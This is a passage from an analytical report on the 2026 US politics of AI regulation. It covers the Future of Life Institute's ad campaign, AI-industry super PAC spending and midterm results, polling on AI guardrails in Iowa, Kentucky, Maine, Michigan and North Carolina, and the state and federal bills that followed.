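Leading the Future mostly backed favorites in the fall. Sledge found that, up to late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Some of Leading the Future's choices were hard to connect with its purpose. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group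 spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

Its donors were also losing interest. At the end of September, news broke that Brockman had told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give the second $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he called the matter "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to trace the decision to pressure from employees. An aide to Ron Conway, whose firm SV Angel had given $500,000, said Conway regretted donating. The main super PAC reported no new donations for the third quarter. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

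Newer groups also opposed Leading the Future. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC supported by tech workers, had spent $1.2 million against Leading the Future's candidates by mid-October, and Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending.

Fear of a backlash explains the retreat better than a lack of cash does. Opponents were already using Leading the Future's support in attack ads, and the group still had more than $20 million in the bank. Its spending on safe incumbents may still help it, because they are almost certain to be in Congress when it votes on AI and may remember who helped them.

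### The results of 3 November

Democrats won control of Congress, Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Among competitive general election races, Leading the Future spent the most on the South Carolina Senate race, where it supported the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Two of the group's super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Graham by Stan's count just after the election, and $5.2 million by the latest tally. The race accounted for about half of the group's general election spending.

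Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". FLI's head of US policy also claimed a win for the pro-human movement. The cryptocurrency industry, whose methods Leading the Future had copied, insisted that it had done well. A Fairshake spokesman pointed out that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. White replied that the network had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that, as of the morning after the election, the two industries had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner.

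These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI money can buy a close election, but weaker evidence that voters were punishing candidates over AI. The simplest explanation for the losses is that 2026 was a good year for Democrats and much of the money in close races had gone to Republicans. Public First wants stronger safeguards, yet most of the Republicans it supported in the closest races lost too.

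## Did voters in the five states already want regulation?

Most voters in the five states almost certainly wanted regulation already, although the size of the majority depends a lot on the question. At the launch, Hardin wrote that "a large majority" in all five states expressed strong support for regulating AI, but cited no poll. From 2 to 8 February, the AI Policy Institute (2026) polled 3,969 likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races, including all of the five except Kentucky. The survey ended the day before FLI's ads started.

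### Iowa, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina

The table gives the percentage of voters who chose each side. The rest weren't sure.

| Choice | Iowa | Maine | Michigan | North Carolina |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory safety guardrails v. no regulation | 83–4 | 87–5 | 80–7 | 79–6 |
| Support v. oppose required safety tests before release | 70–8 | 77–6 | 73–10 | 72–10 |
| Guardrails v. a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 61–22 | 63–25 | 56–25 | 56–25 |
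| States may regulate AI v. states may not | 42–29 | 49–29 | 49–27 | 49–25 |
| States may regulate alongside Congress v. federal law overrides them | 42–36 | 49–32 | 50–32 | 45–35 |

The margin of error for all eight states together is 2.1 points. The state samples range from 329 people in Maine to 572 in Michigan, so their margins are larger, probably about 6 points, or 7 in Maine. An error of that size is far too small to account for a lead of 83 to 4, but it means Iowans may have been evenly split on whether federal law should override state laws.

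Republicans wanted guardrails about as much as Democrats did. In Iowa, Michigan and North Carolina, 82% of Republicans chose guardrails over no regulation, and in Maine 85% did. In January, the AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026) recorded similar results for the same question, with 81% for guardrails and 8% for no regulation across ten closely contested House districts, including one in Iowa and one in Michigan.

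So Hardin was right about the large majority, but less clearly right that the support was "strong", because the survey measured which approach people preferred and not how much they cared.

The AI Policy Institute isn't neutral. Its stated mission is to educate people about the "urgent need for public oversight" of AI, and it has a sister organization that lobbies for this. But it doesn't seem to have exaggerated its results. *New Polling* (2026), the institute's summary for the press, says that 55% of voters in the eight states were more concerned than excited about AI, while the institute's detailed tables add up to 63%.

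The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which has no position on AI policy, got similar results. Its *Common Ground 2026* (2026) covers surveys of 11 competitive states and 28 House districts in May and June. Across these places, 75% to 83% of adults wanted a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI, and 71% to 85% wanted new AI programs to pass a government test before making important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The program briefs people on a proposal before asking about it, so these answers should be more considered than most. The program's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an Iowa sample of 2,000, but FLI had been advertising there for months by then, so the ads may have influenced the answers. In the program's national survey in February, when the ads had barely started, 80% supported the agency.

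### Kentucky

The AI Policy Institute didn't poll Kentucky, but its results elsewhere make it unlikely that Kentuckians opposed AI guardrails. Support ranged only from 74% in Alaska to 87% in Maine. Kentucky is a very Republican state, but party seems to have little effect on support, which was 81% among people who voted for Trump in 2024 and 84% among those who voted for Kamala Harris.

### Agreement on rules, but not on who writes them

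Voters were much less united on whether states should be allowed to regulate AI, which was the question politicians were fighting over. Across the eight states, 45% thought they should, 28% thought they shouldn't and 26% weren't sure.

By 52% to 29%, Maine's Republicans wanted federal law to override state AI laws. This was awkward for FLI, which aimed its Maine ads at Republicans. The poll included only 107 Maine Republicans, so the true gap could be much smaller, but Republicans in Michigan and North Carolina also leaned toward a federal override. A Maine Republican could want AI regulated and still agree with Trump that the states shouldn't do it.

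However, voters who want a single federal law don't necessarily want to block state laws before one exists. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gave 1,007 likely voters nationwide a third choice. Half wanted states to regulate until Congress passed a law, which is close to Senator Blackburn's position. Another 20% wanted states to set rules indefinitely, and only 16% wanted to bar them from regulating. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) cites the institute's earlier finding that Americans opposed the moratorium by three to one. Preemption therefore seems fairly popular when people can assume that federal rules will replace state laws, but very unpopular when nothing would replace them.

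In December 2025, a Fox News poll found that 8 in 10 voters wanted a careful approach to developing AI, but they disagreed about whom to trust to oversee it: 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

### FLI's own poll

FLI ran a national poll of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. The poll tested the principles that FLI published two weeks later in the Pro-Human AI Declaration. It can't support what Hardin said at the campaign's launch, because it was done after the launch and wasn't broken down by state.

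In the first part of the poll, people read six pairs of opposing statements and chose the statement in each pair that they agreed with more. In the second part, they read the principles one at a time and said whether they agreed. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) describes the results as a "clear mandate for policymakers".

When FLI announced the declaration, Hardin picked out two numbers. The most popular principle, with 83% agreement, was that "Humanity must remain in control of AI", and the second, with 77%, was that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI. Both figures come from the part of the poll with no opposing statements. (The ranking was also wrong. A principle about humans having the authority to understand, limit and override AI got 85%.)

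### How the wording changes the answer

Only 4% disagreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, but that statement is hard to disagree with. People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, especially when they haven't thought about the subject. An agree-or-disagree question with no counterargument therefore produces about the highest level of agreement a pollster can get.

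Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) gives the full wording of the poll, so its two parts can be compared. When the poll paired human control with an opposing statement, that AI should run with more independence "because speed and scale matter", support for human control fell from 83% to 77% and opposition rose from 4% to 11%. On children, 77% agreed that companies must not "exploit" them. When the alternative was letting AI be a tutor, coach or companion for users who want one, 73% preferred stricter protection and 15% preferred the alternative.

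These changes are small, partly because the pairs of statements weren't very balanced either. The statement for human control also said that AI companies should be honest about what their products can do, which almost nobody opposes. The opposing statement criticized "mandatory human oversight", so someone who wanted light regulation and honest companies had no good option.

The AI Policy Institute's main question asked voters to choose between guardrails that would stop AI from helping to make bioweapons and no regulation of AI developers at all. Few people in the debate openly wanted the second option, and even Leading the Future said it wanted a federal framework. The 81% result therefore shows that voters rejected an extreme position, but not that they would support any particular bill.

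Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports responses to a more balanced question, which gave each side a reason its supporters would recognize. 59% of Americans said AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Strict regulation still led by more than two to one, but the gap was much smaller than 81 to 6.

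Another fair approach is to ask whether there is too much or too little regulation now. In June, a poll of registered voters by The Center Square, a news service, found that 45% thought there was too little, 23% about the right amount and 13% too much. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Neither pollster has an obvious stake in the answer, yet their results differ by 20 points, so wording and sampling can matter as much as who is paying for the poll.

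Sponsors affect poll results mainly by choosing what to ask. FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, published a poll the day after FLI's launch in which 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about everyday uses of AI. The same share were concerned about government regulation in this area. FLI didn't ask about that second concern, which is a natural question for a free-speech group. People can have both concerns, and a politician could cite either poll.

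The choice of alternatives matters most for FLI's most radical demand, a conditional ban on superintelligence. In FLI's poll, 69% agreed with the ban, but respondents couldn't choose a milder policy instead. The AI Policy Institute asked about a related proposal, a temporary ban on any AI more powerful than existing systems. Across the eight states, voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 60% to 15%, but preferred guardrails to the ban by 59% to 24%. The proposals aren't identical, and a voter might well want to ban superintelligence but not the next version of ChatGPT. Still, a lot of support for a ban seems to come from people who want something done and would be satisfied with less. The AI Policy Institute interprets its own June results similarly.

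Many people also don't have a settled opinion. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that around a fifth of people answer "not sure" to some of Pew's questions about AI.

### Worry about AI was older than the campaign

National polls unconnected to FLI show the same unease, and most of it developed years before the ads. According to the Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. In June 2026 it was 52% again, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

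The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of Americans held that view in a survey conducted 17–23 February, the same week as FLI's poll. Only 2% thought AI was advancing too slowly, and 19% thought the pace was about right. FLI's ads had been running for only eight days in five states when the Pew survey began, so they can't explain much of the unease.

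The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 42% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, while 17% expected a positive one.

Not every poll was so negative. In March, the Napolitan News Service (2026) found that 39% of registered voters thought programs like ChatGPT were good for America and 39% thought they were bad. Eight months earlier, 48% had said good and 28% bad, so these voters were also becoming more negative about AI.

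None of these national questions is about regulation. Someone can think AI is advancing too quickly and still doubt that the government would help. Around the time of the launch, Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

### Support and salience

A politician can safely ignore an opinion that 80% of voters hold if it doesn't affect how any of them vote. Salience, or how much an issue affects people's votes, is therefore separate from which side they take.

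Few Kentucky voters named AI as the state's most important issue when the campaign began. For *President Trump & Governor Beshear with Majority Job Approval* (2026), Emerson College Polling asked 1,000 likely voters between 31 January and 2 February to name that issue. The economy came first with 39%, followed by healthcare (15%), threats to democracy (14%), housing affordability (10%) and education (8%). All other issues, including AI, shared the remaining 14%. Some voters who chose the economy may have been thinking about AI, though. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that 7 in 10 Americans expected AI to cut jobs.

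AI looks much more important when pollsters ask about it directly. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters considered it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI. But they didn't have to rank AI against anything else, and many would presumably say the same about roads or veterans' care. The AI Policy Institute found in June that 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that prediction doesn't show whether AI would affect their own votes.

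It is harder to say how many votes AI would decide by November. Voters' attention was probably rising, because many candidates were running ads about the tech industry by the fall, and campaigns don't usually spend money on subjects they think voters will ignore. But the super PACs' reluctance to mention AI is evidence against that.

Some of the attention was also about data centers, which "Hands" and "Wisdom" don't cover. A data center near someone's home is easier to vote against than a chatbot that might affect how their grandchildren date. In Georgia, *AJC poll* (Donastorg, 2026) reported in October that majorities of both parties supported regulating AI and that most Georgians opposed data centers.

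### What was left for the ads to do

The campaign looks like a poor way to win people over, because so few were left to persuade. In Iowa, 83% already preferred guardrails to no regulation, and convincing everyone who was unsure would have added only 13 points. Among voters aged 65 and over, who watch the most traditional television, support across the eight states was already 88%.

The campaign makes more sense as an attempt to make AI regulation a more important issue to people. One of Hardin's stated goals was to show that policymakers were out of step with voters, and Cardinal & Pine said the campaign in North Carolina aimed to convince state lawmakers that they were running out of time. Neither goal requires changing many people's minds.

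A small share of voters could also decide a close Senate race if they chose a candidate because of AI. If 3% of a state's voters did so, and favored the candidate who supports regulation by eight to one, that candidate would gain about 2.3 points on the opponent. If nobody voted on AI, even an 80% majority for regulation wouldn't help either candidate.

But this works only if voters can tell the candidates apart, which is difficult because regulation is so popular. Almost any candidate can say they support "guardrails", including one who would start by blocking the states' own AI rules. As a charity, FLI couldn't use its ads to expose that candidate.

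## What did lawmakers do after the ads began?

Lawmakers in the five states agreed about AI almost as readily as voters did. Several bills passed one chamber with no votes against them, but most went no further. Iowa and Maine enacted new AI laws, Kentucky's main AI bills died in April, and by the summer the leading bills in Michigan and North Carolina had stalled after passing one chamber.

| State | Bill | Subject | Outcome |
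| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iowa | SF 2417 | Chatbots and children | Law, applies from 1 July 2027 |
| Kentucky | HB 227 | AI companions and social media | Lost its AI provisions, then died in the Senate |
| Kentucky | HB 455 | AI in therapy | Died in the Senate |
| Kentucky | HB 593 | Data centers' power costs | Died on the last day of the session |
| Maine | LD 2162 | Chatbots and children | Died without funding |
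| Maine | LD 2082 | AI in therapy | Law, in force since 14 July 2026 |
| Maine | LD 307 | Pause on large data centers | Vetoed |
| Michigan | SB 760 | Chatbots and children | Passed the Senate, went to a House committee |
| North Carolina | HB 301 | Social media, and AI in schools | Passed the Senate, but the House rejected the changes |
| North Carolina | SB 963 | Licenses for chatbots | Sent to a Senate committee |

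None of the new laws in Iowa and Maine requires companies to have their AI tested before release, a step Aguirre had called the "bare minimum". The laws also do not put safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models, which Utah's HB 286 would have done.

### Iowa

Iowa came closest to what "Wisdom" seems to ask for. The state Senate passed SF 2417 48–0 on 24 February, 15 days after the ads started. FastDemocracy's *SF 2417* (2026) shows that the bill began as committee draft SSB 3011. Iowa numbers these drafts from 3001 each election year, so senators had almost certainly written this one, the 11th, before the campaign. The House also passed the bill unanimously, and Governor Kim Reynolds had signed it by early May, according to the Office of the Governor of Iowa's *Governor Kim Reynolds signed the following bills into law* (2026).

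The law applies to companies that offer the public a chatbot whose main purpose is to simulate human conversation. According to the final text, the Iowa Legislature's *Senate File 2417*, such a company must:

- tell minors that they are talking to AI, either constantly or at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, simulating romance or simulating emotional dependence on a minor
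- not give minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged
- offer privacy controls to minors and, in some cases, to their parents
- have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm, including an effort to refer them to a crisis service

The second item is close to the declaration's clause on exploiting children through emotional attachment. But a company has these duties toward minors only if it knows, or is "reasonably certain", that the user is under 18. It doesn't have to check anyone's age, so a company that would rather not know can avoid asking. (Checking would have its own cost, since adults would have to prove their age too.)

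The penalties are also light. A company that breaks the law owes $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000, or the actual damages if those are higher. The $500,000 cap is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in Utah's bill. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so parents can't sue under it, though they may still be able to bring a case like the one Megan Garcia brought in Florida.

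Representative Austin Harris, a Republican, told the House that chatbots had encouraged people seeking mental health advice to harm themselves. He called the bill "a start for now", and the Democrat Aime Wichtendahl also wanted later sessions to go further, according to Government Technology's *Iowa Bill Restricting AI Chatbots Heads to Governor’s Desk*.

The nonpartisan Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *State of Artificial Intelligence Laws* (2026) describes SF 2417 as the legislature's "first law that directly addresses AI." Iowa passed laws against AI-made sexual images in 2024, but those punish people who misuse AI and don't regulate the companies that provide it. Other AI bills failed in 2026, including one on doctors' use of AI and one on who owns what an AI system produces.

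### Kentucky

Kentucky state representative Matt Lockett, a Republican, introduced HB 227 on 7 January to regulate AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or partners. The bill would have made AI companion platforms and social media companies check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a child could keep an account.

On 18 February, nine days after FLI's ads began, a Kentucky House committee deleted every reference to AI companions from a bill, leaving only its social media provisions. The House passed the amended bill by 96 votes to 0 on 9 March. The Senate sent it to its judiciary committee, took it out twice for formal readings, sent it back both times and never voted on it, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 227* (2026).

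Hoptown Chronicle's *KY bill regulating kids’ social media had bipartisan support, AG backing* (2026) reports that Lockett blames the bill's failure on Meta, whose lobbying "kicked into high gear" after the House vote. Meta reported spending only about $5,600 on lobbying during the session, for this bill and others. FLI had promised at least $100,000 for each state, about 18 times as much. If Lockett is right, a few conversations with senators outweighed a unanimous House vote and the state attorney general's support. But sponsors often blame lobbyists when a bill fails. Lindsey Tichenor, a Republican senator, said the failure "should not be viewed as opposition" and offered to promote the bill in the Senate next time. Lockett plans to introduce it again in 2027.

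Two bills on AI and mental health also failed. HB 455 would have restricted how licensed therapists use AI and banned anyone from advertising therapy not provided by a licensed professional. The House removed the bill's ban on AI interacting directly with clients, then passed it 88 to 7. The next day it reached the Senate's Committee on Committees, which assigns bills to other committees, and it stayed there, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 455* (2026). HB 641, on mental health chatbots, never left its House committee.

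A Kentucky bill on data centers got further. HB 593, sponsored by the Republican Josh Bray, would have made data center owners pay for power lines and other infrastructure built to serve them. The House passed it 90 to 8, but it stalled in the Senate. Supporters then added its text to another bill, and a House committee removed that text on 15 April, the last day of the session. Asked who had blocked it, Bray said it was "just the Senate in general", according to WKYU's *Kentucky data center regulations stripped from bill as legislative session closes* (2026). Bray had said in February that Google, Meta and Amazon supported the bill. The main opponent was the state's largest electric utility, which wanted to set its own terms for data centers.

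Governor Andy Beshear, a Democrat, then did part of this on his own. On 6 August he ordered companies that want to build data centers to show how they would cover all their own energy costs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Andy Beshear orders data centers to prove they won’t hurt Kentucky ratepayers* (2026). Robert Stivers, the Republican Senate president, dismissed the order as political theater, the Kentucky Association of Counties reported. Stivers had championed Kentucky's 50-year tax exemption for data center equipment.

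### Maine

Maine considered a stricter chatbot rule than Iowa did. LD 2162 would have stopped companies from letting minors use any chatbot with "human-like features", meaning features that convey humanity, sentience or emotion, according to BillTrack50's *ME LD2162* (2026). That might cover most chatbots, since nearly all talk in a friendly, human way.

It also divided legislators more. The House voted for it 104 to 43 and the Senate 20 to 14. On 13 April, the Senate put it on the special appropriations table, where bills that cost money wait for funding, and it died there when the legislature adjourned on 29 April (LegiScan, *ME LD2162*, 2026). According to the fiscal note in the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate and Prevent Children's Access to Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, the bill would have cost $437,081 in fiscal year 2027–28, mainly for a lawyer in the attorney general's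 office. That is about 31 cents per resident, so senators who really wanted the bill could presumably have found the money.

Besides money, LD 2162 needed more votes. It was an emergency bill, which in Maine requires two-thirds of all members in each chamber. That means 24 senators, four more than had voted for it. The sponsors could have dropped the emergency clause, but the narrow vote suggests that the bill was more controversial than one would expect from the polls on AI guardrails.

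Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, signed LD 2082, on AI in therapy, on 13 April, according to the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Therapists may use AI for paperwork and other support only if they take full responsibility for what it does, according to the law firm Orrick's tracker, *Maine*. Nobody may offer AI therapy without a licensed professional. Maine also enacted a rule in March on disclosing AI in political ads, but a bill to stop insurers from using AI to deny health claims failed.

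The biggest fight was over LD 307, which would have been the country's first statewide pause on data centers. It would have blocked permits for data centers with a load of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Mills vetoed it on 24 April, even though she said a "moratorium is appropriate". *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, published by the Office of the Governor of Maine, says she objected because the bill made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in Jay. Jay had lost hundreds of jobs when the mill closed in 2023, and the $550 million project was supposed to bring some back.

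The House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, 20 votes short of the required two-thirds (Othot, *Maine Lawmakers Uphold Mills’ Surprise Veto of AI Datacenter Moratorium*, 2026). Mills set up a council to study data centers instead. She had also signed LD 713, which excludes data centers from two of the state's business tax breaks (Stateside, *2026 Maine Legislative Session Wrap Up*, 2026).

The argument in Maine was partly about jobs. The ad "Hands" presents AI as a threat to people who work with their hands, but in Jay an AI data center was one of the few offers of new work.

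### Michigan and North Carolina

Michigan's SB 760 is tougher than Iowa's law in almost every respect. It would make companies verify users' ages and limit the features of companion chatbots they offer to children. Fines could reach $25,000 per violation, and minors or their guardians could sue, according to LegiPlex's *Senate Bill 760* (2025). Democratic Senator Dayna Polehanki introduced the bill in December 2025, so it too predates the ads.

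The Michigan Senate passed the chatbot bill on 29 April with three bills on social media, as part of the "Kids Over Clicks" package, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan Senate passes ‘Kids Over Clicks’ bill targeting social media addiction* (2026). Aric Nesbitt, a Republican, voted against the legislation because he thought it didn't go far enough, WCSY reported in *‘Kids Over Clicks’ legislation, aimed at protecting kids from chatbots*.

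SB 760 went to the House Committee on Communications and Technology the same day, and LegiList's *SB 760* (2025) lists no later action. Democrats control Michigan's Senate and Republicans its House, which makes almost any bill harder to pass. The session runs to the end of December, so the bill hasn't expired. Michigan legislators also proposed a pause on new data centers until April 2027.

North Carolina's bills were more ambitious but made less progress. SB 963 would require a license from the state's Department of Justice for any chatbot that "substantially" handles health information, starting in January 2027, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Of the five states' proposals, this came closest to Aguirre's comparison with drugs, because a company would need the state's permission to operate. The bill defines health information to include data about users' mental health, so the rule might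 cover ChatGPT as well as specialized medical chatbots. The bill went to the Senate rules committee on 4 May and was still there in June.

Two other North Carolina bills were about work, the subject of "Hands". HB 1161 would require bias audits of software that makes employment decisions, according to Ungovr's *North Carolina*, an online guide to AI law. It would only help people competing for a job, and wouldn't stop an employer from replacing that job with AI. The other bill, the Protecting Workers in the Age of AI Act, went to a committee in May.

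HB 301 had the best chance of becoming law. Its fifth version would require addictive social media platforms to protect users under 16, and would set standards, policies and training for AI in schools, according to the staff analysis *Social Media & AI Safety* (Gwyn, 2026). The Senate passed a revised version 48–0 on 10 June. According to Ungovr, the House had passed a different version 106–6 in 2025 and rejected the Senate's changes. By July the two chambers had not agreed on a text.

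The unanimous votes in Kentucky and North Carolina are limited evidence of support for the bills. Legislators get immediate credit for voting for child safety, and the other chamber can still stop a bill without anyone voting against it. This is what one would expect if voters strongly favor regulation but rarely choose a candidate because of it.

When explaining these decisions in public, sponsors and governors in the five states talked about suicides, children's screen time, electricity bills and a closed paper mill. None of them seems to have mentioned Protect What's Human.

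### States without the ads

Many states where FLI did not advertise also passed AI laws in 2026. Nebraska's governor signed a chatbot safety law on 17 April, two days after the Iowa House voted on SF 2417. AI Law Wiki's *News Iowa SF 2417 Chatbot 2026* (2026) calls Iowa's bill the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, which is also the name of Nebraska's law, so the two states may have worked from the same model. Washington State enacted a law that makes companion chatbots identify themselves as non-human and respond to users who mention self-harm, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). (Engine lobbies for startups, hence the "patchwork".)

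Maine's therapy law was one of several. Five states, including Colorado, restricted AI therapy in 2026, and Illinois and Nevada had done so the year before, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). States already license therapists, so legislators could extend a familiar rule without deciding how to regulate AI in general. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of New York signed the kind of pause on data centers that Maine's governor had vetoed.

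The laws closest to FLI's program came from states outside the campaign. In its newsletter, FLI called a bill that Illinois passed in late spring "America's strongest AI safety bill". If that is right, the bill went further than New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of frontier models to plan for risks and report incidents.

California went further on outside assessment. In September Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, enacted SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that a companion law, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors by 2029. These laws address Aguirre's complaint that nobody outside a company examines its systems. But he also wanted someone who could say no, and assessing a model's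 risks does not give an organization the power to stop its release. Neither law requires the off-switch that FLI's declaration calls for. Newsom had vetoed a bill with such a requirement two years earlier.

FLI worked most closely with the state government of Florida, also outside the campaign. It has two projects with Governor Ron DeSantis's agencies, announced in March, on the psychological and social harms of chatbots. FLI says no governor had formally partnered with a major AI safety group in this way before. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, and his co-founder Meia Chita-Tegmark also joined a discussion of AI policy with DeSantis and families of children harmed by chatbots.

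Unlike an ad, the partnership gave FLI a role in collecting evidence about harm. It also didn't require a bill to pass both chambers. But a governor can end such an arrangement as easily as he started it, and DeSantis's term ends in January 2027.

### Congress

Congress, like the states, agreed most easily on protecting children. On 30 April the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, a bill by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched the vote. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots disclose that they aren't human. Companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves would face criminal penalties, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

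In July, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks, an Iowa Republican, introduced a House bill modeled on Iowa's law, SF 2417, according to her office's *Modeled After Iowa Law, Rep. Miller-Meeks Introduces Bill to Shield Kids* (2026). This is a small example of how state laws can help Congress by providing text that both parties have already supported in a state.

States kept passing AI laws despite the push to block them, and Newsom was still signing new ones in September. By then, some supporters of that push were asking for federal safety rules. Ted Cruz, who had led the fight for the moratorium in 2025, was negotiating an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune. OpenAI, which had asked for preemption in March 2025, was now lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements and said it would also support some state legislation. These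 positions don't necessarily conflict with preemption, because a federal safety law could also override state laws, which may be part of its appeal to Cruz.

People who knew about the senators' negotiations told the news site Semafor that the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, LaCasse reported. Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had warned that the race to build self-improving AI might cause human extinction. FLI had left that danger out of its television ads. Members of Congress were also worried about a cyberattack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hawley blamed the attack on a "reckless" OpenAI test and planned an investigation.

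FLI had some direct access to Congress. Bernie Sanders invited Tegmark to brief lawmakers in a closed session in September, along with the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Sanders was also preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly. His bill was at least as strong as anything in FLI's declaration, but it had much less chance of passing than the bill from Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune, which itself looked unlikely to pass before the November election.

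### The White House

Trump accepted some safety measures during 2026 but resisted binding rules. According to FLI's newsletters, he endorsed an AI "kill switch" in the spring and signed another executive order on AI around June. In August, the White House gave several technology companies an outline of a voluntary security framework that involves reviewing frontier models before wider release.

This appears to be what Aguirre asked for, except that companies can refuse. It's hard to say how much the reviews would achieve, because the White House didn't publish the details. LaCasse reported that more than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked for the details, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get them.

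In October, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, he told reporters that he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). About two weeks later, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Both statements are compatible with a voluntary framework but harder to reconcile with the independent standards and legal liability in FLI's declaration.

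Democrats will control Congress from January, and some of them want a select committee on AI with the power to demand documents and testimony. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who is leading the effort with Ted Lieu of California, said that AI is "one of the top issues — if not the top issue" when he talks to voters. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' leader in the House, is reportedly open to the idea, though Democrats on existing committees may not want to give up their jurisdiction over AI. A select committee could question AI companies without Trump's agreement, but any new AI law would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

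## Did the ads change anything, and how could one tell?

No public evidence shows whether the ads changed anything. FLI doesn't seem to have published how many people saw them, or how many signed up for its alerts or wrote to a legislator as a result. It hasn't published polls of the same places before and after the ads. Hardin set no target at the launch to measure the campaign against.

FLI publishes numbers for other projects on its take-action page. It says more than 100 million people have watched and shared its *Slaughterbots* videos, and more than 33,000 have signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause. (The same page later lists 31,810 signers, so FLI's own counts need some caution.) The page gives no figure for Protect What's Human, and the highlights of FLI's monthly newsletters through early November don't include any results from the campaign.

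This silence is only weak evidence that the ads failed, because FLI may have tested them privately. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) reports that political campaigns increasingly run experiments on their own ads but keep most of the results to themselves.

### Reach is not persuasion

A count of views would be weak evidence that the ads changed anything. The full $8 million would buy about 267 million showings at $30 per thousand, but some counted viewers wouldn't have been watching, and about four in five already wanted AI guardrails.

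Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital ads that ran more than 1.1 million times, and found a small effect on the Democrats' share of the vote in each precinct. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, studied a program with a budget close to FLI's, which spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media ads against Donald Trump. In an experiment on 2 million voters in five battleground states, the ads had no detectable effect, on average, on whether people voted. The researchers measured turnout, so the ads may still have changed some minds. The program cost more than $4 per voter, compared with at most 26 cents per resident for FLI's campaign.

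People who see a message and agree with it may do nothing. In September, a petition asked Congress to regulate AI in response to a viral post by Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic. Resistbot's *Enact AI Regulations Now!!* lists more than 70 million views for the post and 1,577 signers for the petition, or about one signer for every 44,000 views. Most of those viewers never saw the petition, and some probably acted in other ways.

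### What ads for candidates do

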